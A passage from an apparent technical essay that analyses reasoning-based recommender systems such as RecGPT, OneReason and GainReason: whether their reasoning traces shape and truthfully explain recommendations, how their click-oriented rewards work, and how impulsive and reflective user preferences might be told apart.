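A trace summarizes a history and loses detail. The shopper's history might contain the codes of three particular bath thermometers, while the trace records only that she is interested in baby care. *Why Thinking Hurts* argues that a model given both relies too much on the words and too little on the codes, which it calls linguistic inertia. The Kuaishou team calls it textual inertia.

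Attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens, gives only indirect evidence of what determines a prediction. When OpenOneRec wrote a reasoning trace, the share of attention on the codes in the user's history fell by 9.6% for products and 15.5% for ads. Cutting the trace to 32 tokens restored the share for products.

The researchers also compared two differences in the scores the model gives to possible items:

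δ = score(history and trace) − score(history)

b = score(trace) − score(history)

δ is the change in score from adding the trace, and b is the score from the trace alone minus the score from the history alone. Their correlation was 0.68 for products, which the researchers interpret as the text dominating the prediction. However, both formulas subtract the same history score, which by itself creates a correlation. If the three sets of scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would still be 0.5.

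The proposed remedy shortens the trace to one sentence about what the user prefers. It also runs the model with part of the history hidden, so that the text dominates, and subtracts a share of the resulting scores from the main ones. With both changes, the larger OpenOneRec model's top ten included 3.90% of the products users chose, compared with 3.78% without reasoning. For ads, the figures were 4.04% and 3.93%. A short statement of preference may help, but the gains could also come partly or wholly from the subtraction.

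OneReason tries to prevent the problem by connecting item codes to words more thoroughly during training, but some of it remains. When the trained model had to find an item from a written description, the correct item was among its 64 attempts 5.24% of the time without a reasoning trace and 1.35% of the time with one.

### Rewarding the parts that help

Training usually rewards a whole reasoning trace based on the item recommended after it, so a useless sentence gets credit when the recommendation is right. *Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation* examined individual sentences during this kind of training and found that sentences making the right item less likely were about as common as those making it more likely.

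The paper's own method, GainReason, rewards each sentence for the change it produces:

reward for sentence j = ℓ_j − ℓ_(j−1)

where ℓ_j is the average log probability of the tokens in the target's code after the model has read j sentences. Added up over the trace, these rewards equal the likelihood gain divided by the number of code tokens.

In an invented example, the thermometer starts with a probability of 0.020, and the trace has three sentences. Leaving out the division by code length, the gains are:

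| Sentence | Probability afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| She bought running shoes. | 0.016 | −0.22 |
| She searched for a bath thermometer and left without buying one. | 0.060 | +1.32 |
| She probably has a new baby. | 0.066 | +0.10 |

Nearly all the gain comes from repeating something already in the log. The sentence about her motive adds little, so this kind of training would only weakly favor producing it.

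The researchers built GainReason and four rival methods on the same model, then tested each with and without reasoning. With the rival methods, reasoning generally improved accuracy on Amazon's industrial products, reduced it on films and television, and made little difference on Yelp businesses. With GainReason, reasoning improved accuracy on all three, by averages of 5.8%, 2.3% and 7.4% respectively.

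On films, GainReason's top five included the right item 5.25% of the time without a trace and 5.41% with one. Evo-Rec, a rival, scored 5.28% without a trace and 5.26% with one. GainReason was no better than Evo-Rec at recommending directly, so its lead came from the traces. This is good evidence that writing a trace can improve a prediction. However, the datasets are small, with average histories of four to six items, so the gain might not be the same size on Taobao or Kuaishou.

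GainReason also trains the model to make better use of traces whose total gain is close to zero, because a trace can contain useful information that the model fails to use when it chooses an item.

In *From Interests to Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Di and colleagues (2026) test the stated interests separately from the final recommendation. Their recommender writes a summary of the user's history, a list of interests the user may have next, and an item code. A separate search model, which doesn't change during training, searches the catalog using each interest as a query. If the item the user chose is among the top results, the recommender receives a reward for that interest.

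Suppose the model lists running socks, baby bath accessories, late-night snacks and gym bags, then recommends crisps. If only "baby bath accessories" retrieves the target item, a thermometer, only that line gets the positive reward for retrieval. Ordinary training would treat the whole attempt as a failure.

This method improved recommendations on three Amazon datasets. In another test, on video games, Zhu and colleagues used the correct answer to pick the most relevant interest and based the final choice on it. That improved the results further, but a live system couldn't pick the interest this way because it wouldn't have the correct answer.

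### Whether the stated intent causes the choice

A written trace does affect the recommendation in a broad sense. The model computes the item's code from everything before it, including the trace, and the likelihood gains show that the probabilities change. On the deflationary view, though, the description of the user may not be responsible. The extra computation could produce the same effect, or the trace could help by repeating a word like "bath", regardless of any conclusion it contains about babies.

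Extra computation can help without a stated intent, as Su and colleagues showed with their training module. The internal steps in *Where Reasoning Matters* also make recommendations more accurate without any readable text.

*Why Thinking Hurts* includes an experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of the words themselves. The researchers generated traces as usual, then replaced up to 90% of each trace's tokens with a meaningless marker, keeping the length the same. If the words were the main reason the model paid less attention to the history, removing them should have restored that attention. But the share of attention on the history rose by only about 1.5%, and the correlation between δ and b rose from 0.68 to 0.87. Much of the trace's influence therefore seems not to depend on its content. However, a long run of meaningless markers is an unusual input and could itself have disrupted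 the model.

Other results suggest that the content of the reasoning matters. In the separate work on sampling several traces for each example, Zhu found that traces became much shorter during reinforcement learning while recommendations improved. If the benefit came mainly from the number of tokens, shorter traces should have made recommendations worse. In the GainReason experiments, individual sentences could raise or lower the right item's probability, which more computation alone wouldn't explain. And the search model in *From Interests to Semantic IDs* receives only the text of an interest, so that text must contain enough information to find the item.

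A direct test would change only one statement in the reasoning, from "she has a new baby" to "she is buying a present for a colleague", and check whether the recommendation changes from nappies to gift wrap. OneReason's four diagnostics instead measure the likelihood gain, its growth along the reasoning trace, whether the cited items exist, and whether they appear in the user's history.

Some systems guarantee by design that part of the stated intent has an effect. RecGPT uses its tags to search for products, so changing a tag from "baby bath thermometer" to "protein crisps" changes the candidates. Zhu and colleagues offer an optional mode in which the model can choose only among items retrieved using its stated interests. Neither design shows that the reasoning before the tag or interest produced it.

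### Whether the trace gives the true motive

Every accuracy measure above checks a trace against what the user chose next, not why they chose it. A trace saying that the user has a new baby can increase the predicted likelihood of a hooded towel by the same amount even if the user is buying the towel as a present for a colleague.

A trace can even become more useful while describing the evidence less accurately. Before OneReason was trained on successful traces, 97.92% of the existing items cited in its product traces came from the user's history. Afterwards, 83.33% did, so about one in six was an item the user hadn't interacted with. During that training, the average likelihood gain for products went from negative to positive.

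The fall may be less dramatic than it looks. The published table doesn't include the number of citations, and 83.33% is five in six, so the sample could be small. Citation reliability rose from 97.50% to 100% for videos and from 94.93% to 99.20% for ads, but slipped from 100% to 98.82% for live streams. Even a perfect score would only mean that the cited items were real and in the user's history. A trace could cite the running shoes and the thermometer search correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the baby.

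The way developers produce training traces adds to the doubt. Zhu and colleagues' teacher model, like OneReason's, had access to the next item when it explained a user's history. Both models could write a plausible explanation for that item, whether or not it matched the user's actual reasoning.

RecGPT-V3's latent tokens make the question harder, because we have to check both whether the tokens influence the tags and whether the text decoded from them describes that influence accurately. The accuracy results suggest that a model with latent tokens performs about as well as one with written traces, but they don't show what the tokens represent.

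The decoded text can't have caused the recommendation, because the model writes it after the tags. The badminton player's "offensive style" might come from the latent tokens, or the model might be inferring it again from the user's clicks. The model learned to reconstruct traces generated by DeepSeek-V3.2, so even a perfect reconstruction would give only DeepSeek-V3.2's interpretation of the player.

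## What the reasoning is trained to maximize

A recommender can make a correct inference about a shopper, and use it to change what she sees, without helping her. If it infers that she snacks when she is tired, it could hold back the crisps at midnight or offer them when she is most likely to buy. Which it learns to do depends largely on its labels (the answers it imitates in supervised fine-tuning) and on its reward in reinforcement learning.

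### Labels from the last two weeks

Alibaba trained the two main models in RecGPT's first version differently. It trained the interest model to imitate lists that had passed the tests of reasonableness and willingness. The tag model also started with approved examples, but Alibaba updates it every two weeks on what users clicked and bought in the past 14 days.

*RecGPT Technical Report* describes how these records become training examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, first removes records that don't fit the user's preferences or the season, such as accidental clicks. For each remaining record, it infers an interest and a rationale that would explain the behavior, and the item's title serves as the tag. Software then keeps at most two examples per product category for each user, so that popular categories don't dominate.

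If the shopper clicks on chili crisps, QwQ-32B then writes an interest to fit the click, such as snack food. The resulting example might pair the product's title with that interest and the rationale that she often looks at snacks in the evening. The tag model learns to produce all three together, so it learns which interests to cite for the products people click on.

The cleaning step checks whether a click is typical of the user, not whether she is glad she made it. QwQ-32B might remove a single snack click from a history full of running gear, but snack clicks ten nights in a row would look like a solid preference. The cleaning step is therefore more likely to keep a habit the user regrets than a click made on a whim.

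The update made the tags slightly better at predicting behavior, raising their category hit rate (HR@30) from 36.71% to 37.76%.

The retrieval model that turns tags into products also learns from clicks. It learns to score clicked items above unclicked ones for each user, and to match clicked items with their own tags. Both the behavior score and the tag score therefore depend on clicks, whatever weight the system gives to each.

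### Rewarding tags that cover the next interactions

In the second version, each expert learns to write tags for its persona. For the training labels, GPT-4 picks the product categories that fit the persona from those the user interacted with next. Each training example needs exactly 15 labels, so if there are too few, GPT-4 makes up plausible ones. Those labels reflect GPT-4's guesses about the persona rather than anything the user did.

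Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes several sets of tags for the same input, and training compares each set's reward with the group's average. The main part of the reward is recall:

R_acc = |G ∩ P| / |G|

G is the set of product categories the user interacted with next, P is the set of categories the predicted tags belong to, and vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. Suppose the shopper next looks at thermometers, hooded towels, crisps and running socks. If the tags cover everything except the socks, R_acc is 3/4, with the crisps contributing as much as the thermometers.

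The model receives this reward only if its tags also meet three minimum standards. In slightly simplified notation, *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* gives the total as

R = R_acc × 1[A ≥ τ_A] × 1[D ≥ τ_D] × 1[L ≥ τ_L]

A, D and L are the scores for alignment with human quality standards, for diversity and for length, and each τ is the threshold for its score. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so failing any one test makes the whole reward zero.

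The team also tried adding the four scores together, but the model drifted toward the easier goals, such as diversity, at the expense of accuracy. Its hit rate fell from 29.20% before reinforcement learning to 27.38%, whereas the version with thresholds reached 32.60%.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

The third version keeps the thresholds but replaces recall with a forecast. The system retrieves items for a set of tags, Taobao's live ranking model predicts how likely the user is to click on each one, and the reward averages the highest scores:

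r_ctr(y) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

R(y) = r_ctr(y) × 1[A ≥ τ_A] × 1[D ≥ τ_D] × 1[L ≥ τ_L]

Here y is the set of tags, s₁ is the highest click score among the retrieved items, s₂ is the second highest, and so on. K is the number of scores averaged, which Alibaba set to 100. The other symbols mean the same as before.

*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* gives two reasons for the change. With recall as the reward, different sets of tags for the same user could earn identical rewards, which left the model with nothing to learn from. Recall also did not account for the rest of the live system, so tags could score well in training and then retrieve products that the ranker would place low on the list.

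Suppose the planner has set up a food expert for the midnight shopper, and the expert writes two sets of tags during training. One set describes crisps and chocolate, and the other describes unsalted nuts and dried fruit. Both pass all three thresholds. The 100 highest-scoring items have a mean predicted click rate of 0.08 for the first set and 0.05 for the second, similar in scale to the averages of 0.062 to 0.068 that Alibaba reports. The rewards are:

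R(crisps and chocolate) = 0.08 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.08

R(nuts and fruit) = 0.05 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.05

The average is 0.065, so the first set is 0.015 above it and the second is 0.015 below. Training makes the model more likely to write tags for crisps and chocolate, and less likely to write tags for nuts and fruit.

The formula does not account for which set the shopper would endorse. The reward is 0.08 whether she is trying to stop eating crisps at midnight or is content to keep eating them.

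The change also makes the reward depend less directly on real behavior. Under recall, tags could earn a reward for a purchase that no other model had expected, but under the new formula that purchase matters only if it later changes the ranker's predictions. RecGPT began as an alternative to learning "clicks from clicks", but its reasoning model now learns from another model's click predictions. It can still find products that older retrieval methods would miss, though training favors the ones the ranker already rates highly.

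Reinforcement learning raised the mean click score by about 5%, from 0.0649 to 0.0679. The training appears to have maximized this same score, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked as designed. The hit rate against users' actual clicks also rose, which suggests that the model didn't just learn to exploit quirks in the ranker.

The reward scores the tags but not the reasoning behind them, so a false account of the shopper can be rewarded as much as a true one. In one published trace, decoded from the latent tokens of an expert in bags, the expert's stated task is to "recommend the products the user is most likely to click next".

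### What the thresholds protect

The alignment score uses the first version's tests of a good tag but applies them to the persona instead of the interest. If the shopper's expert specialized in baby care, tags for crisps would probably fail these tests, even if they were expected to get many clicks. The threshold therefore helps stop the model from making every expert recommend snacks.

The diversity score measures how far apart the tags are in meaning, so ten tags for versions of the same crisps would score low. The length score gives full marks to tags of six to eleven words, which are long enough to be informative without narrowing the search too much.

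These protections are useful because the model would otherwise propose anything likely to get a click. But they are minimum standards, so a set gains nothing by exceeding them. Suppose the alignment threshold is 0.7, the nuts and fruit score 0.95, and the crisps and chocolate score 0.72. Both sets pass, and the crisps and chocolate still win by 0.08 to 0.05.

The human standards also reach the model indirectly. Annotators grade examples, a judge model learns to imitate their grades, and a reward model learns from the judge. The judge agreed with the annotators 82.48% of the time when identifying top-quality tags.

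For the short captions that accompany products, the second version reverses this arrangement, with judged quality as the reward to maximize and diversity as the threshold. This shows that a reward doesn't have to be built around clicks. However, one of the seven quality criteria is attractiveness, which *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* describes in terms of emotional appeal and persuasive power. The criteria also require accuracy, but a caption that makes the shopper want the product more will tend to score better.

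### What the ranking stage lets through

Because the first version of RecGPT left the ranking stage unchanged, there is a limit to what even a perfect inference can achieve.

Suppose the system correctly infers that the shopper wants a bath thermometer and adds 20 thermometers to a short list that already contains 100 snacks. The ranker predicts a 5% chance that she will click each thermometer and an 8% chance for each snack. If it sorts only by predicted clicks and the screen has room for ten products, she sees ten snacks and no thermometers.

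Inferring the user's intent helps when it finds an item that the ranker would score highly but retrieval missed, which could happen often in a catalog of millions of products. But when what she would want on reflection conflicts with what she is predicted to click, the ranker still ranks items by predicted clicks.

When the ranker gives low scores to products that fit the inferred intent, a platform could change the ranker to give weight to that intent. The third version of RecGPT instead trains the language model to propose what the ranker scores highly. This makes the two stages more consistent, but it also makes the language model less likely to propose something different that might have served the shopper better.

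The second version reserves some space for the language models' products. The exposure rule described earlier, which compares each item's score with a cut-off, is a simplified solution to this problem:

maximize Σ xᵢsᵢ − (λ/2) Σ xᵢ²

subject to Σ [xᵢoᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)ō] ≥ C and Q ≤ Σ xᵢ ≤ P

The variable xᵢ is the probability that item i gets extra exposure. As before, sᵢ and oᵢ are the revenue expected from clicks and from purchases, and ō is the average of oᵢ. λ sets the size of the penalty for concentrating exposure on a few high-revenue items. C is the minimum purchase revenue, and Q and P are the minimum and maximum numbers of items that get extra exposure.

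The system therefore maximizes click revenue, minus the penalty, while keeping purchase revenue above a floor. Even within the places Q reserves, revenue determines which suggestions are selected.

### Kuaishou's rewards

OneRec-Think's reinforcement learning rewards the model for predicting the right next item. OneReason's reward also depends on how varied the recommendations are. According to *OneReason Technical Report*, the model generates n item codes from each reasoning trace, and each code earns

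R = hit × (m − 1) / (n − 1)

The hit is 1 if the code matches an item the user later chose, and 0 otherwise. The number of different first tokens among the n codes is m. Since the first token roughly indicates the kind of item, the fraction measures how many kinds the trace led to.

If a trace produces five codes with three different first tokens, a correct code gets a reward of 1 × 2/4 = 0.5. If all five codes start with the same token, the fraction is zero, so even a correct code gets no reward. If the reasoning correctly identifies a bath thermometer as the item the shopper wants, and the trace then produces only codes for bath thermometers, it could therefore get no reward.

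The variety factor makes sense for a feed that has to cover several possible interests, and the Kuaishou team found that it made reasoning more effective in its live-stream tests. It is less suited to someone with one clear goal.

What the reward encourages also depends on what counts as choosing an item. OneReason's benchmark uses a different signal for each domain:

- for videos, a watch time in the top quarter for videos of similar length
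- for products, a click
- for ads, a conversion such as a payment or activating an app
- for live streams, a user's first gift to the streamer

The training targets may differ from these. Apart from the product clicks, they require more commitment than an ordinary click, and comparing videos of similar length keeps long videos from scoring higher just because they are long. They still measure how strongly a person responds and leave out what the person thinks of it later. For example, someone might give a streamer money late at night and regret it the next morning.

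OneReason's reward is closer to real behavior than RecGPT-V3's because it is based on items people chose rather than on a ranker's predictions. In deployment, however, a separate ranker again makes the final selection. The team also says that its method for generating items doesn't yet account for business value, which it considers a shortcoming to address.

### Purchases and return visits as evidence

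These rewards are easier to defend if behavior reveals something about what users value. A purchase costs money and usually takes more thought than a click, so the shopper's order for running shoes is better evidence of what she wants than a tap on a snack offer. If an app regularly sold her things she regretted, she might stop using it. Kleinberg et al. similarly argue for relying on deliberate acts.

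The argument depends on evidence from purchases, so it works best for the first two versions of RecGPT, which learn from purchases as well as clicks. Even there, the second version's recall gives a category the same credit whether the user bought something in it or only clicked. The reward in the third and newest version doesn't include purchases, though other parts of the system may still take them into account.

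Purchases can also be a poor guide to what people value. One possible measure of purchase revenue in the second version's exposure formula is gross merchandise value, which Alibaba defines to include returned orders. A dress that someone buys on impulse and returns could therefore count as a success. Alibaba also tracks completed purchases, and a reward based on what people keep would be a better guide.

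None of the published reward formulas includes return visits. In 2025, the RecGPT team listed long-term platform health among its goals for reinforcement learning, but the reward it published a year later has no term for it. Rewarding return visits would help penalize recommendations that drive people away. It would do less about habits that people regret but keep up, such as buying midnight snacks, because those habits also bring people back.

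### Training on what people say they want

The reasoning recommenders described so far learn from behavior logs, other models' predictions, or graders' assessments of their output. None learns from user surveys, reports of regret or users' stated goals, though a company could be using such data without disclosing it.

The closest is a questionnaire that Alibaba used to evaluate the first version of RecGPT. Evaluators read users' histories and then judged, from the users' point of view, whether a page of recommendations felt repetitive. Alibaba did not use their answers in training.

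The RecGPT-V3 reward formula could serve a different goal. Suppose a survey-based model predicts that people like the shopper would be glad the next day to have bought 40% of the items in the crisps set and 70% of those in the nuts set. If these figures replaced the click scores, the rewards would be 0.40 and 0.70, and the same training procedure would favor the nuts and fruit. The language model, the thresholds and the retrieval step could stay the same.

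Khambatta and colleagues have already trained simpler recommenders on people's ideal preferences for news, so the basic idea is workable. Scaling it up is harder, because Taobao's ranker can score any item for any user, while a survey covers only a small sample of people and products. For the rest, the platform would have to predict the answers, mostly from behavior.

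## Whether reflective interests can be inferred from behavior

Behavior can reveal what people would endorse only if people who are glad they have a habit act differently from people who regret it. It isn't obvious that this is true of late-night snacking.

### Two systems in one user

Consider two invented video feeds. In feed A, each item is worth 1 to the user on reflection, and after each item there is a 0.5 chance that she continues to the next. In feed B, each item is worth only 0.15, but the chance of continuing is 0.9. If c is the chance of continuing, the expected number of items is

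1 + c + c² + … = 1 / (1 − c)

She therefore watches 2 items on average in feed A and 10 in feed B. On reflection, a visit to feed A is worth 2 × 1 = 2.0 to her and a visit to feed B is worth 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. An A/B test that counted items watched would favor feed B by five to one, though she would be better off with feed A. If each item takes up time she could otherwise spend on something worth 0.1 to her, the gap widens, and the visits are worth 1.8 and 0.5.

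This is a simplified version of the model that Kleinberg and colleagues built to explain cases like the party guest and the potato chips. In the full model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". System 1 acts faster and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how system 1 will behave. The model treats system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants.

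Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks system 1.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the time on something else.

The model then gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

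In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit that the user wants. The second covers the part after she has had enough, when she keeps scrolling, gains nothing and loses W per item. If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app.

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, raising the moreishness has this effect:

| Moreishness (p) | Expected length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
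| 0 | 2 items | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 items | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that gradually raised p would see longer and longer visits until the user abruptly quit. The visits are longest at p = 0.8, where she gains nothing from them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only moreishness varies. The model assumes that the platform wants to help its users and takes long visits as a sign of success, so the result doesn't require a greedy platform.

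The problem can't be detected from visit lengths either, however many are recorded. A feed with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 has the same distribution of visit lengths as one with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, with an average of six items in both. Each visit adds together two random stretches, and swapping p and q only swaps the stretches. But the user's expected benefit is 0 in the first feed and 9 in the second.

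Engagement can still be a good guide. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the user's benefit. Bath thermometers probably meet both conditions. When the two goals conflict, the most engaging content is either more moreish than the best content for the user, or less valuable per item but slower to satisfy her, such as a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

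Removing every temptation is not always best either, because moreish items may also be more enjoyable. If v in the example rises steadily from 3 to 4 as moreishness, p, goes from 0 to 1, the user benefits most when p is about 0.29. Visits are longest when p is about 0.85, where her benefit is again zero.

The model describes someone going through a stream of content, so it fits Kuaishou's videos better than Taobao purchases. But the difficulty it identifies also applies to the midnight shopper, whose clicks could come from either system.

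### What ten nights of clicks can show

Bayes' rule gives the exact condition for learning something from her behavior. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × P(signal | endorses the habit) / P(signal | regrets the habit)

Suppose that half of the people with her history are content with their snacking and half regret it. The probability that she endorses hers is then 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. If both groups click on snack offers on 70% of nights, each click multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.7 = 1, so the probability is still 0.5 after ten nights of clicks.

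Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. In this example, regret is not identifiable from clicks. A longer reasoning trace can't change that, because it uses the same clicks. If the model becomes confident that she regrets her snacks, that confidence must come from its assumptions.

A different signal, such as a planned purchase, could help. Suppose that 40% of the people who endorse the habit also add crisps to a grocery order they plan during the day, compared with 10% of those who regret it. Seeing such an order multiplies the odds that a person endorses the habit by four, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Another signal of the same strength would raise it to 0.94, but only if the two signals were independent within each group. A five-star review of the crisps might not be independent of the order, since people who plan to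 buy crisps probably also review them well.

But the platform has to know the 40% and 10% figures. Its log doesn't show which users are content or regretful, so it has to ask some of them or rely on a theory about how regret affects behavior.

Reasoning could help detect signals that a simpler model would miss. If a shopper had bought a kitchen box with a time lock, a language model could treat the purchase as a sign that she wants to limit her snacking. A model that only fits behavior logs might learn that people who buy these boxes also click on crisps.

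### Behavior that takes more thought

Deliberate acts may signal reflective interests. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), data from high-volume settings mostly reflects fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn from those reactions. This is a reason to keep searches and drop ordinary clicks, as RecGPT's interest model does.

Choices made in advance may reveal even more about reflective interests. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) cites a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix that found a difference between the films people queued and the order in which they watched them. The paper also reports that one author's first Netflix order was the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, which the author returned unwatched after four months and finally saw on a 15-hour flight.

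Planning a purchase doesn't prove that someone endorses the desire behind it. Someone who knows they will want crisps at midnight may stock up in advance and still wish they didn't want them. Searching for the same crisps a week later shows that the desire has lasted, but people can also have lasting habits that they regret.

Returns are good evidence of regret for some purchases, though a dress may have been returned because it was the wrong size. They don't help with snacks, because people regret those after eating them, when they can no longer return them.

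A platform can also create evidence by interrupting people. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest putting a break into the feed to give the user's system 2 a chance to end the visit. In the first of the two six-item feeds, four items come after the user has had enough, compared with one in the second. A break at a random point should therefore end many more visits to the first. They also suggest tracking how many people open the app, because longer visits by fewer people could mean the content has become more moreish.

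Some people try to steer a recommender by choosing carefully what they engage with. In the model from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), this is hard for users who are drawn on impulse to different items from the ones they find rewarding.

### Asking some of the people

Asking users how many items they wanted to watch would distinguish the two six-item feeds. The average answer should be two for the first feed and five for the second. The first feed therefore has four unwanted items per visit, and solving p/(1 − p) = 4 gives its moreishness, p = 0.8.

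Anwar and colleagues combine people's choices with their ratings. Each item has an "enrichment" u, which is its real value to the user, and a "temptation" v, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but with different weights:

choice score = a × u + (1 − a) × v

rating score = b × u + (1 − b) × v

The key assumption is that b is larger than a, because people think more when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose crisps have an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9, and nuts have 6 and 4. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.75, crisps have the higher choice score (7.25 to 4.5), but nuts have the higher rating score (5.5 to 3.75). If the platform knew both scores and both weights, it could solve the two equations for each item's enrichment and temptation.

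In practice, the method also has to estimate the weights. It outperformed recommenders based on clicks alone or ratings alone in simulations, including one using ratings from the film site MovieLens. The MovieLens data doesn't record which films people were offered, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment. The test therefore shows that the method works if the model is right, but not whether people's ratings really are free of temptation.

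Anwar and colleagues also point out that recommending an enriching item helps only if the person chooses it. If the shopper would ignore the nuts and buy crisps from another app, recommending them does not help her. A moderately tempting product that she would be fairly glad to have bought might serve her better.

People know things about their own tastes that platforms don't. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared MovieLens members' predictions of how they would rate films they hadn't seen with the predictions of several recommenders. The main sample was 551 predictions by 277 members who rated the film at least a day later. The members' predictions correlated at 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Adding a member's prediction to all the information available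 to the recommenders reduced the mean squared error by 26%.

The advantage was smaller for ranking each member's films. Members ordered 72% of pairs correctly and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. A member's earlier predictions about other films couldn't replace a prediction about the film in question, so a platform would have to keep asking for new ones. That would be difficult, since 98.8% of the 3 million prompts went unanswered. The study also measured liking rather than endorsement, and someone could correctly predict that they would give a thriller five stars but still regret staying up to watch it.

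Broad questions about interests seem to miss a lot. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared 698 news readers' stated interests with their clicks. The category a reader clicked most was among their stated interests in 77% of cases, compared with 55% to 62% in two tests with shuffled or random interests. But the average overlap between the full sets of stated and most-clicked categories was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mismatch could mean that readers click on news they don't value or that they forget to list things they do value, and the comparison doesn't show which.

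### Reading usefulness from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate impulse from usefulness without asking anyone. The researchers, who work at Meta, start from the idea that people keep returning to an app that is useful to them, while the pull of a merely moreish session soon fades. They model how often a user opens the app as

visit rate = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

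The sum runs over all past visits, s is the time since each one, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past sessions. α₁ is the average number of further visits that a session directly triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the average number it directly triggers through usefulness. Both depend on how well the items in that session match the user's impulsive and reflective preferences. β₁ and β₂ determine how fast each effect fades, and β₁ is larger than β₂ under the assumption that impulse fades faster.

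Suppose an evening session of snack offers has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, while a session that helped the shopper find a thermometer has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. With the decay rates used in most of the paper's experiments, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, the snack session adds 1.7 to the visit rate immediately afterwards and the thermometer session adds 0.8. One unit of time later, these effects have fallen to 0.07 and 0.15, respectively.

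Each session triggers 0.5 further visits in total, so a platform that counted only return visits would value the sessions equally. The method instead depends on when people return.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that in this model, enough data on visits would determine both kinds of preference. The proof requires that the decay rates differ, that the user sees sufficiently varied items, and that the platform already has a numerical description of each item. It also requires that the items shown in a session don't depend on when the user visited before. A live recommender would probably violate this condition, because it updates what it shows after each visit.

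The researchers tested the method on visits simulated with their own model. It recovered the simulated user's preferences, and recommending by estimated usefulness gave the highest possible benefit. Recommending by engagement gave about half as much, even when impulse and usefulness conflicted only slightly.

One of these tests used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from users who behave very similarly. But this assumes that people who behave alike also have the same reflective preferences, which is in doubt for the snack clickers.

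The assumption about fading is a bigger problem for regretted habits. When the researchers made both effects fade at the same rate, the method could not separate the two kinds of preference. If snack offers bring the shopper back every night for months, their pull fades slowly, and the model could misclassify it as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction and that nobody has yet tested their model in a real-world setting. The method seems more promising for clickbait, which people soon tire of, than for habits that persist despite regret.

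### What a language model knows about people

Behavior also can't reveal an interest in something the app never shows. Suppose a shopping app has space for one product. Any shopper has a 50% chance of clicking on a phone case and gets a benefit of 1 if they do. One in ten shoppers is left-handed. These shoppers have a 60% chance of clicking on left-handed scissors and get a benefit of 10 if they do, and nobody else clicks on the scissors. If the app doesn't know whether a shopper is left-handed, the phone case brings an average of 0.5 clicks and a benefit of 0.5, while the scissors bring only 0.06 clicks but a benefit of 0.6.

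A system that maximizes clicks always shows the phone case, so it never collects evidence of which shoppers are left-handed. If the page had room for both products, the shop could learn this with little loss. Even then, the log would count a click on the left-handed scissors the same as a click on the phone case, although the scissors are worth ten times as much to the shopper.

A language model might not need the experiment. If a shopper once bought a left-handed guitar, the model could infer that she might want the left-handed scissors, since its training text describes how annoying ordinary scissors are for left-handed people. The service view is most convincing here because the inference uses information from outside the log about what is useful to people.

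The same kind of knowledge could improve the starting probability in Bayes' rule. People write about wishing they snacked less at night, but rarely about regretting buying a bath thermometer. A language model could therefore start with a 0.3 probability that someone endorses their midnight snacks and 0.98 for the thermometer, instead of 0.5 for both. Other people's experience can be a good guide. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction than from information about the event itself.

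But a starting probability describes people in general. Even if 70% of midnight snackers do regret the habit, a system that hides snacks from all of them will be wrong about the other 30%. It will treat two shoppers with the same history alike, even when only one regrets snacking. The probability may also be wrong, because people who regret their snacks may write about them more than people who don't.

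The risk of stereotyping grows when the model also uses personal attributes such as age and gender, as RecGPT's does. Suppose a model's training data contains more about women regretting snacking than about men regretting it, and the model starts with a 0.3 probability that a woman endorses her snacking and a 0.6 probability that a man endorses his. A woman and a man then each add crisps to a planned grocery order, which multiplies the odds by four. The probabilities become 0.63 for her and 0.86 for him. If the system shows snacks only above 0.75, the man sees them and the woman doesn't, although they behaved identically.

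Such a difference would be justified if it matched what women and men say in surveys. Without that evidence, a fluent explanation could make the stereotype look like an insight into the individual. For example, the model might write that a woman "is trying to eat more healthily" based only on her gender and clicks.

### What the willingness criterion separates

RecGPT's willingness criterion comes closer than any other part of the published system to testing what people really want. But it separates what people like from what they need, which is different from separating what they want on impulse from what they endorse on reflection.

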